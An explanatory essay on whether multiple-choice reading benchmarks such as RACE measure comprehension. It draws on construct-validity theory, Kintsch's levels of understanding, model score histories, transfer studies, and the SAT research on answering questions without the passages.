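# Construct Validity of Multiple-Choice Reading-Comprehension Benchmarks

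## What a reading test claims to measure

A multiple-choice reading-comprehension benchmark is a collection of passages and questions about them, each with several answer options, that researchers use to test language models. The model receives a passage, a question and the options, and its score is the share of questions for which it picks the option that the test's writers marked as correct. Schools have long tested pupils this way, and the researchers who adopted the format also adopted its usual interpretation, that a higher score means a better reader.

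A model can choose the right answer without understanding the passage. It may have known the fact beforehand, ruled out obviously silly options, or matched a phrase in one option to a phrase in the text, so interpreting a correct answer as evidence of comprehension needs support. Psychologists treat this as a problem of construct validity and have worked on it since the 1950s. RACE, a benchmark that a group at Carnegie Mellon University released in 2017, is a good place to study the problem because teachers in China wrote its questions to test teenagers learning English rather than machines.

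### One passage, five items

The sample passage in *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) is a short story about the origin of the postage stamp. A mail coach brings a letter for Alice Brown to an English village at a time when the receiver pays the postage. She studies the envelope, hands it back and tells the mailman that she cannot afford it. A gentleman takes pity on her and pays. Alice then explains that she no longer needs the letter, because her fiancé Tom, who has gone to London to look for work, had agreed to mark the envelope with a cross if he was well and a circle if he had found a job. The gentleman, Sir Rowland Hill, works out a plan for cheap postage that the sender pays by buying a stamp. The government accepts the plan, and the first stamp, the Penny Black, comes out in 1840.

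Five questions follow the story. An item is one question with its answer options and passage, so this story supplies five items. The fourth question is an unfinished sentence, "The idea of using stamps was thought of by", and the options are the government, Sir Rowland Hill, Alice Brown and Tom. Hill is the key, the option scored as correct. The other three are distractors, options the teacher wrote to be wrong but plausible. They are plausible because each has a part in the story. The government adopted the plan, Tom drew signs on an envelope, and Alice gave Hill a reason to think about postage.

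A reader who answers by comprehension has to connect the unnamed gentleman who pays for the letter with the Sir Rowland Hill of a later line, notice that his plan includes buying a stamp, and distinguish him from the government that accepted the plan. But anyone who has read a little postal history can earn the same point without reading the passage. A solver who knows no postal history may also earn it by elimination. "Tom" and "Alice Brown" seem unlikely names for an inventor in an exam question, and of the two remaining options, a knight with a full name seems more likely than a government to have thought of the idea.

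The second item, on why the girl handed the letter back, is harder to answer by a shortcut. One distractor is that she had no money for the postage, which is nearly what Alice tells the mailman. Lexical matching, or choosing an answer because its words or close paraphrases of them appear in the passage, leads to this distractor. The key is that she already knew what was in the letter, and to reach it a reader must accept Alice's later explanation over her earlier excuse. Knowing about Rowland Hill doesn't help. The item is not perfect. Nothing in the story establishes that Alice had the money, and she says herself that there is nothing in the letter, so strictly there was nothing written for her to know. Most careful readers will still see which answer the examiner wanted, but seeing that is a separate skill from understanding the story.

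One item on a passage can therefore be much more open to shortcuts than another. A shortcut is a way of reaching the correct answer without the skill the item is meant to test. A benchmark score averages over thousands of items that vary in this way.

### Where RACE's items came from

Lai and colleagues collected 137,918 passages and 519,878 exam questions from three free public websites in China. They removed questions that did not have exactly four options, material that relied on an image or a table, and duplicate passages. They also removed questions containing the word "underlined" or "paragraph", because underlining and paragraph divisions are difficult to reproduce in the dataset's plain text. One website stored its answers as pictures of letters, so they ran two character-recognition programs on the pictures and dropped the answers on which the programs disagreed. This left 27,933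 passages and 97,687 questions, a little under a fifth of the original questions. Lai and colleagues do not report how many questions each step removed.

The collection has two parts, which follow the Chinese school system:

| Part | Students' ages | Passages | Questions | Average passage length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle school (RACE-M) | 12–15 | 7,139 | 28,293 | 231 |
| High school (RACE-H) | 15–18 | 20,794 | 69,394 | 353 |
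| Whole of RACE | 12–18 | 27,933 | 97,687 | 322 |

The high-school part supplies 71% of the questions, so overall accuracy on RACE mostly reflects accuracy on high-school questions. The group set aside about 5% of each part for tuning and another 5%, or 4,934 questions in total, for the final test. This left 87,866 questions with answer keys for training.

### Accuracy, chance and training

Accuracy is the share of items on which the solver picks the answer marked correct. With four options, blind guessing scores 25% on average, so that is the floor. On a test of 4,934 questions, the standard deviation of a blind guesser's score is only about 0.6 percentage points, and the random baseline in the RACE paper was 24.9%.

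Scores above the 25% expected from guessing are hard to interpret. Suppose a solver understands a share k of the items perfectly and guesses blindly on the rest. Its expected accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. The best neural network in the 2017 paper scored 44.1%, which under this assumption would mean that it understood about a quarter of the items. A solver that understands nothing but can rule out some distractors could get the same score. If it guesses among the remaining options, its expected accuracy is 33% on items where it rules out one distractor and 50% where it rules out two. Ruling out two on roughly two-thirds of the items and one on the rest therefore also gives about 44%. Both solvers are simplified, and a real system will be some mixture, but adding more items of the same kind would not separate them by accuracy alone. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change the input, look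 at which items each one misses, or compare them with solvers whose abilities are already known.

How the system prepared for the test also matters. The neural networks in the RACE paper, the Stanford Attentive Reader and the Gated-Attention Reader, started from ready-made numerical representations of words and learned the rest of the task from RACE's training questions and their answer keys. Researchers later took language models already trained on large amounts of general text and adjusted their parameters on a benchmark's training items, which is called fine-tuning. A model that is only prompted receives the passage, question and options as text with an instruction to choose, perhaps after a few solved examples, and its parameters do not change. Researchers usually test today's large general-purpose models this way.

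Scores from fine-tuned and prompted models may be misleading for different reasons. Fine-tuning exposes a model to tens of thousands of keys from the same group of exam writers. If those writers tend to make keys slightly longer than distractors, for example, or word them more cautiously, the model can learn these patterns instead of learning to read the passage. Prompted models do not get this fine-tuning, but their training data may well include benchmark items or their answers, since RACE has been free to download since 2017 and the exams were on public websites before that. Researchers call this contamination.

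### Construct validity

Researchers can't observe reading comprehension directly, only what a reader does, such as ticking an option, writing a summary or asking a question afterwards. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) called this kind of attribute a "construct", meaning "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". They were writing about tests that can't be validated by either of two simpler checks. An employer who has applicants manipulate blocks can compare their scores with their later job performance, without needing to know what the blocks measure. A tester who has defined the full set of relevant tasks can check that the test samples it fairly. Neither check works for comprehension, because there is no undisputed measure of it to compare scores with and no agreed list of everything it includes. The investigator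 therefore has to ask what accounts for the differences in scores.

Cronbach and Meehl propose checking whether a test measures a construct by embedding the construct in a theory and testing the theory's predictions. They call this theory a nomological network, a system of laws that tie the construct to other constructs and, at some point, to things one can observe. If comprehension of the passage produces high RACE scores, then scores should drop when the passage is missing, and people who read well by other measures should do well on RACE. A failed prediction shows that something is wrong, but doesn't by itself locate the fault. When two tests that should correlate do not, Cronbach and Meehl note, the fault may lie in either test or in how the investigator formulated the construct. Most experiments on reading benchmarks have the same ambiguity.

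Two other observations in the 1955 paper apply well to machine reading. The first is that if coaching improves a pupil's intellectual functioning in school, a test that responds to the coaching is a valid measure of that functioning, but if coaching improves only test taking, the test is a poor measure. Fine-tuning on a benchmark's training items is coaching in this sense, so the natural check is whether the gain carries over to reading outside the benchmark. The second is that the same evidence can support or undermine a test's validity, depending on how the construct is defined. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for overt assault only, and a colleague includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the colleague that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first psychologist that it does not. Similarly, people who define comprehension differently may draw opposite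 conclusions from the same experiment and both reason correctly.

Messick argues in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity belongs to the meaning people give to test scores, not to the test itself. Scores depend on who is answering and in what setting, as well as on the items. RACE's makers note that its passages use simpler vocabulary and constructions than news or Wikipedia articles because the exams are for students learning English as a foreign language. Among fourteen-year-olds in China, much of the variation in scores may come from how much English they know. A model trained on an enormous quantity of English text does not have this limitation. So even firm evidence that these exams sort students properly would not automatically justify interpreting a model's score the same way.

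Messick names two main threats to construct validity and holds that both are present in every assessment. One of them, construct-irrelevant variance, is variation in scores caused by something other than the construct. It can make a test too hard, as when a science test demands so much reading that weak readers who know the science fail it. It can also make a test too easy, as when some readers already know a reading passage well, which is one of Messick's examples. The postal historian who picks Rowland Hill without reading the passage has the same advantage. Cronbach and Meehl had already shown how to estimate irrelevant variance. If creativity by definition excludes knowledge, and a supposed test of creativity correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% of the test's reliable variance (0.40 squared) is unrelated to creativity.

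Construct underrepresentation is the opposite fault, in which a test leaves out important parts of the construct. Lai and colleagues may have introduced it when they filtered RACE. They removed questions containing the word "underlined", many of which presumably asked what a marked word or phrase meant in context, and questions containing the word "paragraph", which asked about the role or content of one part of a text. Most people would consider both kinds of question part of reading, but Lai and colleagues removed them for formatting reasons. They also removed timetables, charts and illustrated advertisements.

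Messick admits that what counts as irrelevant is open to argument. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas seems irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but part of what should be measured in a test of the broader ability that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. Benchmark makers have often not addressed such questions. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. They found that 53.4% presented any evidence of construct validity, under a loose standard that accepted, for example, the makers' suggestion that their design captured users' intentions better.

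### Three levels of understanding a text

Deciding which parts of RACE's variance are irrelevant requires an account of comprehension. The usual starting point is the psychologist Walter Kintsch's model, which *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension* (Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa, 2020) describes as the most influential computational model. Kintsch distinguishes three levels at which a reader represents a text. The surface structure is the text's particular words, phrases and syntax. The textbase is the meaning the text expresses, represented as linked idea units (propositions), so a paraphrase has the same textbase as the original but a different surface structure. The situation model is a mental model of what the text is about, which the reader builds by combining the text with prior knowledge.

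Kintsch and Rawson, in *Comprehension*, illustrate the difference with two sentences from an instructional text on the heart. According to the text, blood can flow from the atria, the upper chambers, down into the ventricles because the walls between them have valves, which open in one direction like trapdoors. A reader with a correct textbase can repeat this and report that it was about valves. To draw correct inferences about how the heart works, the reader must also recall how the four chambers are positioned relative to one another, which the two sentences leave out. Kintsch and Rawson hold that without this knowledge the reader does not really understand the text. They treat the levels as different kinds of information that comprehension may yield, not as separate stores in the mind.

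Experiments support distinguishing memory for a text's wording, for what it expressed (the textbase) and for the situation it describes. *Sentence Memory* (Kintsch, Welsch and colleagues, 1990) analyses a study in which Susan Zimny had people read short accounts of familiar events, such as a trip to the movies, and then asked them which of several test sentences they had seen. Some sentences were verbatim from the text, some were paraphrases, some were inferences that readers reliably draw, and some were new. People who accept a verbatim sentence more readily than its paraphrase must remember the wording, and people who accept a paraphrase more readily than an inference must remember the textbase. If they accept an inference more readily than a new sentence that merely suits the context, they remember the situation. Zimny tested separate groups immediately, after 40 minutes, after two days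 and after four days. Memory for wording showed up only on the immediate test. Memory for the textbase declined but was still above zero after four days, and memory for the situation stayed high throughout. Kintsch and colleagues caution that the rates of forgetting depend on the task and the material, so the exact figures matter less than the differences between the three kinds of memory. In a second experiment, novices in a subject judged test sentences quickly from their wording and textbase, while experts also used a situation model and took longer.

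The Penny Black item about the returned letter shows how the levels bear on a multiple-choice test. The distractor about money fits both the surface of the passage and the textbase, since Alice does tell the mailman that she cannot pay. To have good reason to prefer the key, a reader must model the situation: the couple has a code, Alice has already learned the news from the envelope, and she is making an excuse to avoid the charge. The item about who thought of stamps requires only a decent textbase.

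Kintsch and Rawson count the overall topical structure of a text as part of the textbase, whereas Sugawara and colleagues place it in the situation model. A question that asks for the best title of a passage, as some in RACE do, therefore tests a different level depending on which account is used. Kintsch and Rawson also regard ordinary skilled reading as closer to perception than to problem solving. For example, someone who reads that a turtle sat on a log and a fish swam under the log simply sees that the turtle was above the fish. RACE's makers highlight the large share of their questions that require reasoning, but it is unclear how much of that reasoning is comprehension and how much is the deliberate problem solving that exams reward.

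Prior knowledge raises the most awkward difficulty. In Messick's scheme, familiarity with a passage makes a reading test invalidly easy, but in Kintsch's, a reader needs prior knowledge to build a situation model. The two views are compatible if we distinguish knowledge that helps a reader understand the passage from knowledge that lets the reader answer the questions without reading it, but an accuracy score does not show which kind the reader used.

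Researchers interpret scores on benchmarks like RACE in three ways. Some hold that questions teachers wrote to test human readers also measure comprehension in a machine. Others think the scores largely reflect test-taking skill, aided by prior knowledge and shortcuts. A third group argues that nobody can settle the question until test designers define comprehension and build items to fit the definition. The three groups disagree about what it means when a model answers correctly with the passage missing or scrambled, whether labelling an item with a skill shows that a solver used that skill, and how far comparisons with people support the interpretation of a model's score.

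## The case that exam questions measure comprehension

Teachers who write reading exams want questions that distinguish pupils who understood the passage from those who only glanced at it. Lai and colleagues built RACE on the assumption that such questions could also test whether machines understand a passage. They called the result "a relatively accurate indicator" of a system's ability to comprehend text.

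### Why exams looked better than the alternatives

The argument began with the faults of the reading benchmarks then in use. In most of them, the answer was a piece of the passage. SQuAD required a system to mark the text in a Wikipedia article that answered a question. CNN/Daily Mail required it to fill in a name missing from a sentence about a news story, choosing from the names in the story. A system could often succeed at either task by finding the sentence in the passage that looked most like the question.

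Teachers wrote RACE's answer options as phrases and sentences that need not appear in the passage, so the questions can include ones that copied text could not answer, such as which title suits a passage best. One item asks for the author's attitude to industry awards for quieter appliances, with the options suspicious, positive, enthusiastic and indifferent. A solver cannot find the answer by searching the passage for one of those words. Lai and colleagues classed 59.2% of a sample of items as needing some reasoning, a far larger share than in the older sets.

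The RACE paper makes two further criticisms of older benchmarks. Crowd workers or computer programs had produced most of the questions, which left many errors, and the passages came from a single kind of source, such as news or children's fiction. RACE's exam passages include news, stories, advertisements, biography and philosophy. Its questions are also simpler to score because each has four options and an answer key, so the same answers always get the same score. When a system answers by selecting text from the passage, several selections may be acceptable, so researchers have to measure how much its words overlap with a reference answer.

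Other researchers soon accepted the argument. Xu, Liu and colleagues chose RACE for *Dynamic Fusion Networks for Machine Reading Comprehension* (2017) because its questions came from real exams that test human comprehension. They reasoned that people use different tactics for summarising, inference and deduction, so they built a network that selects one of three ways of comparing the question, options and passage for each item. The network achieved the best RACE result reported at the time.

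A defender doesn't have to claim that every item is good, only that over thousands of items, understanding the passages is the most reliable way to score high. RACE draws on the work of many teachers, so one teacher's bad habits, such as always making the correct answer the longest option, would hardly affect the average. The weak point is that teachers know the tricks teenagers use. A distractor that fools an inattentive fifteen-year-old may not fool a network trained on RACE's answer keys, and a habit common to most exam writers would not average out.

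### Word matching and the first scores

To find out how far a solver could get without understanding, Lai and colleagues used a sliding-window program. The method came from the makers of MCTest, an earlier set of 2,000 four-option questions on stories for seven-year-olds. For each option, the program joins the question and the option into one string of words. It then slides a window of fixed width along the passage and, at each position, adds up the weights of the words that the window and the string share. Rare words carry more weight than common ones, so "mailman" counts for more than "the". The option's score is its best total over all positions:

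score(option) = max over windows W of Σ weight(w), for words w in both W and the string

The program picks the option with the highest score. It ignores grammar and word order within a window, and it does not recognise synonyms.

In the item on why Alice handed the letter back in the Penny Black story, the program credits every option for the window containing "handed it back to the mailman". In the next sentence Alice says she lacks the money to pay, so the distractor about money also gets credit for "money" and "pay". The correct answer, that she already knew what was written in the letter, gains almost nothing, so the program would choose wrongly. It would probably get the item about who thought of stamps right, but only because "Sir Rowland Hill" contains three fairly rare words and "the government" contains one.

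On RACE as a whole, the sliding window scored 32.2%, against 24.9% for random choice. Of the two neural readers, Stanford scored 43.3% and Gated-Attention scored 44.1%. Crowd workers hired by Lai and colleagues scored 73.3% on a sample of the questions.

Lai and colleagues inferred from the sliding window's low score that RACE requires more than matching. The same method scored 51.5% on MCTest, which also has four options. They also calculated that it did 28.6% better than chance on RACE, 50% better on Who-did-What (a set of questions about news events), and 58.5% and 92.2% better on two parts of the Children's Book Test. The comparison with the Children's Book Test is misleading because that test has ten options, so a gain of a few points over a chance score of about 10% looks large. If we assume instead that the method solves some items and guesses the rest, it solves about 10% of RACE,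 7% and 10% of the two parts of the Children's Book Test, 24% of Who-did-What and 36% of MCTest. RACE is still much harder to solve by matching than MCTest or Who-did-What, but no harder than the Children's Book Test.

Even the valid comparisons rule out only crude matching. A system that recognises paraphrases might score much higher without building any model of the situation. The neural readers scored about 12 points higher than the sliding window, but their accuracy does not show how they achieved this.

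The crowd workers' results fit the view better. They scored well above every machine, as expected on a reading test in 2017, and they scored lower on the high-school exams than on the middle-school ones (69.4% against 85.1%). The neural readers scored between 43.0% and 44.2% on both. If these models had understood the passages, they should have scored lower on the high-school exams, where the passages are longer and more difficult.

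### Does the skill carry over to another test?

If training only teaches a system the habits of RACE's exam writers, the gain should disappear on a test written by someone else. Berzak, Malmaud and Levy (2020) provide evidence on this in *STARC*, where they tested RACE-trained systems on OneStopQA, a set of 486 questions they had written about *Guardian* articles. Each paragraph of the articles comes in three versions of different difficulty. The systems included two sizes of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model trained on a large body of general text before fine-tuning. They then trained each neural system further on part of OneStopQA to see how much that would add.

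| System | RACE | OneStopQA, prepared on RACE only | OneStopQA, after further training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 33.9% | 26.7% | 28.2% |
| Stanford Attentive Reader | 42.8% | 30.2% | 34.3% |
| RoBERTa Base | 68.4% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| RoBERTa Large | 82.9% | 85.6% | 86.0% |

(The sliding window does not learn, so its "training" consists of choosing the window's width.)

The Stanford reader lost most of its advantage over guessing when it was tested on OneStopQA instead of RACE, so much of what it had learned was specific to RACE. RoBERTa Large kept its full advantage, scoring 85.6% on OneStopQA, which has different texts and question writers. Training on OneStopQA itself added only 0.4 points. Both neural systems were trained on the same RACE items, so the 40-point difference between them on RACE must come from RoBERTa's design and its earlier training on general text. This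 fits the view that the exams measure comprehension, since wide reading improves comprehension in people too. Like people, RoBERTa Large also did worse on RACE's high-school items (81.3%) than on its middle-school items (86.6%).

This is good evidence that RoBERTa's score did not rest on quirks of Chinese school exams. It is weaker evidence that RoBERTa understood the passages, because shortcuts can also transfer between tests. Ruling out implausible options works on any multiple-choice test, and general knowledge helps with most passages. Berzak and colleagues designed OneStopQA to resist guessing and word matching, which makes shortcuts a less likely explanation. But both tests offer four options with one correct answer, so general skill at that format would raise both scores. The 0.4-point gain is also hard to interpret, because each round of further training used only 18 of the 30 articles,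 which may have been too few to change how a large model answers. A more demanding check would use a different kind of task, such as having the model write its own answers.

### RACE scores from 2017 to 2026

In 2020, Berzak and colleagues already thought that models had little room left for meaningful improvement on RACE. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reports that Claude 3 Opus, then the company's best model, scored 92.9% on the high-school part. Since then, the developers of the leading closed models seem to have stopped publishing RACE results.

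Some developers of open models still report RACE scores. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports scores for five large base models, which have learned from general text but have not yet been trained further to become assistants. RACE is the only benchmark under its heading "Reading Comprehension", so the 2017 interpretation is still in use. By contrast, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, omits RACE and lists DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, among its language benchmarks. Academic researchers also still use RACE. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the full test to 16 open models.

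| Published | System | Preparation | Accuracy on RACE | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Gated-Attention Reader | trained on RACE | 44.1% | Lai and colleagues |
| 2020 | RoBERTa Large | fine-tuned on RACE | 82.9% | Berzak and colleagues |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | prompted, five solved examples | 92.9% (high school only) | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | Mistral Large 3, base | prompted, no examples | 93.3% | *Nemotron 3 Ultra* |
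| June 2026 | Nemotron 3 Ultra, base | prompted, no examples | 92.2% | *Nemotron 3 Ultra* |
| November 2026 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | prompted, three solved examples | 91.4% | Wang and colleagues |

These figures are not strictly comparable. NVIDIA's scores all correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 1,045, the number of high-school passages in RACE's test set. (Nemotron 3 Ultra's 92.15%, for example, is 963 out of 1,045.) NVIDIA's software therefore seems to ask one question per high-school passage and leave out the middle-school exams. Out of 1,045 questions, the best and worst of the five large models are only 14 apart. RACE still distinguishes small models from large ones. Scores in NVIDIA's series rise from 88.0% for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) to 91.0% for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and 92.2% for Ultra. But RACE no longer does much to show which of the largest models reads best.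 Their scores are close to 94.5%, the share of questions that Lai and colleagues judged valid.

The wording of the prompt can matter more than the choice of model. When Wang and colleagues prompted models to reason before answering, the score of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B rose from 67.3% to 82.7%, while that of the older Gemma-7B fell from 44.1% to 28.3%. Neither model's comprehension of English changed between prompts, so such differences are construct-irrelevant variance.

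Results on newer reading tests are mixed. *MRCEval* (2025) found that the best models of early 2025 extracted simple facts from a passage well but struggled with questions about relations and events. In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 42 models 793 reading items from Cambridge English exams, items that the examiners had tried out on students. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 96.2% correctly, and the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 64.3% correctly. The items were public before many of the models were trained, and Chen and colleagues could not rule out that the models had seen them.

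Several models took both RACE and the Cambridge items, which gives a rough update of the transfer test. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters scored 81%, 88% and 91% on RACE but only 59%, 69% and 74% on the Cambridge items. Their order is the same on both tests, as it should be if both measure reading, but their Cambridge scores are 17 to 22 points lower. The newer Qwen3-8B scored about 89% on RACE, slightly below the 14-billion-parameter model, but beat it on the Cambridge items with 77%. The Cambridge items may be harder, since those exams extend to near-native English. The models were also given solved examples on RACE but not on the Cambridge items. A third possible explanation, which would count against RACE, is that the models saw its questions in training. Nobody has separated these explanations, so for now a score of 91% on RACE is poor grounds for expecting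 a similar score on another exam.

### What should follow if the view is right

Lai and colleagues did not test their view by altering the passages, but it has consequences for such experiments. One is that no-passage accuracy, the share of items that a solver answers correctly from the question and options alone, should be near 25% if the items measure comprehension of the passage. It could be somewhat higher, since anyone with the right knowledge can answer a few items, like the one about Rowland Hill, without the passage. A solver that knew the answers to one item in ten and guessed the rest would average 32.5%. A figure far above that would mean that a large part of the score does not depend on reading the passage.

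Damaging the text should also lower scores. If an experimenter shuffles the words within each sentence, the sliding-window program would lose little accuracy, because it ignores word order within its window. A solver that works out who did what to whom should lose much of its accuracy, though perhaps not all, since a reader can sometimes reconstruct a short jumbled sentence.

The view also depends on the teachers having written sound questions. If they did, careful readers with the passage in front of them should choose the answer in the key for nearly every question.

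## The case that scores reflect test-taking skill

Multiple-choice items may measure comprehension badly even if careful readers answer nearly all of them correctly, because people who have never seen the passage may also answer them correctly. Educational psychologists raised this objection to human exams long before anyone applied it to machines. In the 1990s they debated whether it applied to the SAT, the American college-entrance exam that the College Board owns and the Educational Testing Service (ETS) wrote at the time.

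### The SAT without its passages

In *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT*, Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) describe two experiments in which 197 college students answered SAT reading questions without the passages. Each question had five options, so random guessing would average 20% correct, and the students scored well above that.

Katz and colleagues also found that students who did well without the passages tended to have high verbal SAT scores. Items that were hard without the passages also tended to be hard for ordinary test takers, who had the passages. These findings may matter more than above-chance scores alone, because the test would still rank students correctly if they could all gain the same few points without reading.

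Their measure of ordinary difficulty came from a statistic that ETS calls delta. As Owen (1985), in *Tempting the Medicine Freaks*, explains, delta is only a restatement of how many students get an item wrong or leave it blank. ETS finds the point z on a standard normal curve that has a share of the area above it equal to the share of correct answers, and rescales it:

delta = 13 + 4z

An item that half the students answer correctly has a delta of 13, and one that 84% answer correctly has a delta of 9. An "equated" delta also corrects for differences in ability between groups that took different editions of the test.

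Katz and colleagues concluded that performance on the reading task depends substantially on factors unrelated to understanding the passages, which Messick would call construct-irrelevant variance. But the correlation with verbal SAT scores is weaker support than it looks, because the verbal SAT of the time also included antonyms, analogies and sentence completions. A student with a large vocabulary would have done well on it whether or not they read passages well, and would also have found it easier to choose between options without the passage.

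### Freedle and Kostin's defence

Roy Freedle and Irene Kostin of ETS defended the test by asking what makes an item hard. They reasoned that features that make a passage hard to understand should also make its items hard if students answer by understanding the passage, but should hardly matter if students answer from the questions alone.

*The Prediction of SAT Reading Comprehension Item Difficulty for Expository Prose Passages* (Freedle and Kostin, 1991) used features of the text and questions to predict the difficulty of 110 items about a passage's main idea. The features accounted for between 46% and 59% of the variance in difficulty, depending on the analysis. For a wider set of 285 items, which included questions about inferences and explicit statements, they accounted for 21% to 29%.

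Freedle and Kostin (1994), in *Can Multiple-Choice Reading Tests Be Construct-Valid?*, then used this method to test Katz's argument. They sorted 65 predictors into 46 describing the passage and 19 describing the question, and ran stepwise regressions, which add predictors one at a time as long as each improves the prediction. The passage features sometimes accounted for more than half of the variance in difficulty, while the question features accounted for little.

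In their reply, *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, Katz and Lautenschlager (1995) stress the high correlation between performance with and without the passages. They also note that Freedle and Kostin had assumed that the question features measured whatever students use when they do not use the passage. That assumption is doubtful because much of what helps a student without the passage is how silly a distractor sounds, which is hard to code as a variable. If none of the 19 features captures it, the regression will attribute little to the questions, however heavily students rely on them.

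Passage features can also affect the questions. A passage on an abstract subject is likely to come with abstract questions and options, which make the answer harder to guess. The passage's abstractness would then predict difficulty even among students who never saw the passage. This could be checked by using the same 46 features to predict which items are hard without the passages. If the features predicted this equally well, their predictive power would not be evidence that the test measures reading comprehension.

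The number of predictors is another worry. On average, 65 columns of random numbers would account for about 60% (65/109) of the variance in the difficulty of 110 items. Stepwise regression keeps far fewer predictors, but it keeps the ones that happen to fit best. Because 46 of the 65 predictors described the passage and only 19 described the question, a passage predictor was more likely to be kept by chance.

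A 1991 study found that items differed in difficulty depending on whether the main idea came early in the passage or in the middle. The position of the main idea cannot affect students who ignore the passage, so at least some students must have been reading it.

### Answerable without the passage, and still a measure of reading

Both sides could be right, because what students can do without a passage is not necessarily what they do when they have one. If k is again the share of items a student understands, and g is the student's chance of picking the key on the rest, the expected score is

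score = k + (1 − k)g

With five options, a student who understands half the items and guesses blindly on the rest (g = 0.2) scores 60%. A student who understands only 36% of the items but guesses well enough to get 37.5% of the rest right (g = 0.375) gets the same score.

If g were the same for everyone, this would not happen. Even if g were as high as 0.5, scores would still rank students by k, although they would all fall between 50% and 100% and it would take more items to tell two students apart. So an item that many students can answer without the passage can still measure comprehension. Scores become misleading when students differ in g without a corresponding difference in k.

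This changes how to interpret the correlation that Katz and colleagues found. If the students who answer best without the passage also understand passages best, guessing inflates their scores but doesn't change their ranking. Cronbach and Meehl squared the correlation between creativity and arithmetic and called the result irrelevant variance, which worked because they had defined creativity to exclude knowledge. The same calculation doesn't work here because few people would define comprehension to exclude vocabulary or inference, and both help students answer without the passage.

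A measure of k has to come from outside the multiple-choice format. *On the Construct Validity of Multiple-Choice Items for Reading Comprehension* (1990) comes close to providing one. It reports a study in which 590 third-graders at 12 Dutch schools took 32 tests of 16 verbal reasoning abilities, along with a reading test that used either multiple-choice or open-ended questions. The two kinds of reading question drew on the same abilities. This is evidence against the idea that offering options brings in a separate skill, at least among children with little exam practice. The result may not hold for seventeen-year-olds preparing for the SAT.

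### How students answered without reading

While ETS was preparing a revised SAT for March 1994, its researchers studied how students managed the new reading questions without the passages. Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, gave sets of these questions without the passages to verbally able students at eight secondary schools, then asked what strategies they had used. Viadero (1994), in *Testing Column*, reports that 350 students took part and that the researchers compared them with 10,000 others who had answered the questions with the passages in an earlier trial.

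The students without passages beat chance but did worse than the trial group, who had read them. The gap was as much as 21 percentage points on some items, which is not very large for the difference between reading and not reading. But the comparison probably understates how much the passages helped, because Powers and Wilson had chosen able students, who might well have outscored the trial group if they had read the passages too.

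The students most often said that they chose answers consistent with the other questions, or worked out the theme of the missing passage from all the questions and options in the set. These two strategies also led to correct answers more often than the others they reported. Powers and Leung (1995), in *Answering the New SAT Reading-Comprehension Questions Without the Passages*, call the remaining strategies "less construct-relevant", which implies that rebuilding a theme is closer to reading. This is partly right, because a student who assembles a coherent story from scattered questions is doing much of what Kintsch describes readers doing with a text. A college may be content to admit that student, but the correct answers are still not evidence that the student understood the passage.

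Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, based a new defence of the test on this. They showed that students without the passage guess a larger share of items correctly when a set contains more items, because they can pool information across them. As pooling increases, the items that are easy without the passage overlap more with those that are easy with it. Freedle and Kostin attribute this to a search for a coherent theme, which people do with or without the passage, and they conclude that the test is probably valid. Their account explains Katz's correlation without supposing that students rely on tricks. It is less convincing when it treats pooling as an artefact of removing the passage, because students who have the passage also have the whole set of questions. Half of the students in the 1993 study thought that answering without reading might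 help if time was short, though most recommended reading.

The critics were not persuaded. In 1999, *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I* reported results from two parallel forms of the revised test. Students without the passages again did much better than chance, and their scores again correlated strongly with their verbal SAT scores. An item analysis judged more than 60% of the items flawed. How serious this is depends on what counts as a flaw. If 30% of students answer an item correctly without the passage and 80% with it, the item might count as flawed because 30% is better than chance, yet most of the correct answers still require the passage.

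### Test-wiseness

Test-wiseness is psychologists' term for skill at exploiting a test's format and wording. A student who has this skill scores higher than one who lacks it but knows and understands just as much. The five Penny Black questions in RACE offer several chances to use it.

The simplest technique is to eliminate odd options, as when a student rules out Tom as the inventor of the postage stamp. Another is to use one question to answer another. The third Penny Black question asks what Alice's words show, and its options are all about who put signs on the envelope or how she knew what they meant. A student with only the question sheet can infer that the letter carried signs that Alice could probably read. The answer to the second question is therefore probably that she returned the letter because she already knew what it said.

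Test-wise students also distrust sweeping statements. The fifth question asks what effect the high postage had, and one distractor is that people never sent each other letters. A single letter would make that false, so an examiner is unlikely to have made it the key. The actual key, that people tried their best to avoid paying, is harder to disprove. For a similar reason, some students pick the longest option when unsure. Examiners tend to qualify the key so that nobody can dispute it, but they don't need to qualify distractors. The rule is unreliable, and it fails on the question about the returned letter, where the longest option is a distractor.

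Owen, a journalist and critic of ETS, thought the most useful skill was knowing how examiners think. In one of his examples, from a French test, a waiter spills soup in a customer's lap, and the student must choose what the customer exclaims. Owen liked the sarcastic possibilities, such as asking for a spoon, but the correct answer was a dull complaint that the waiter should be more careful. He also obtained confidential notes from an ETS staff review of a 1982 SAT, in which one reviewer admitted finding an answer "only by elimination". Most of Owen's examples are vocabulary questions, but the same skill helps on RACE's item about the returned letter.

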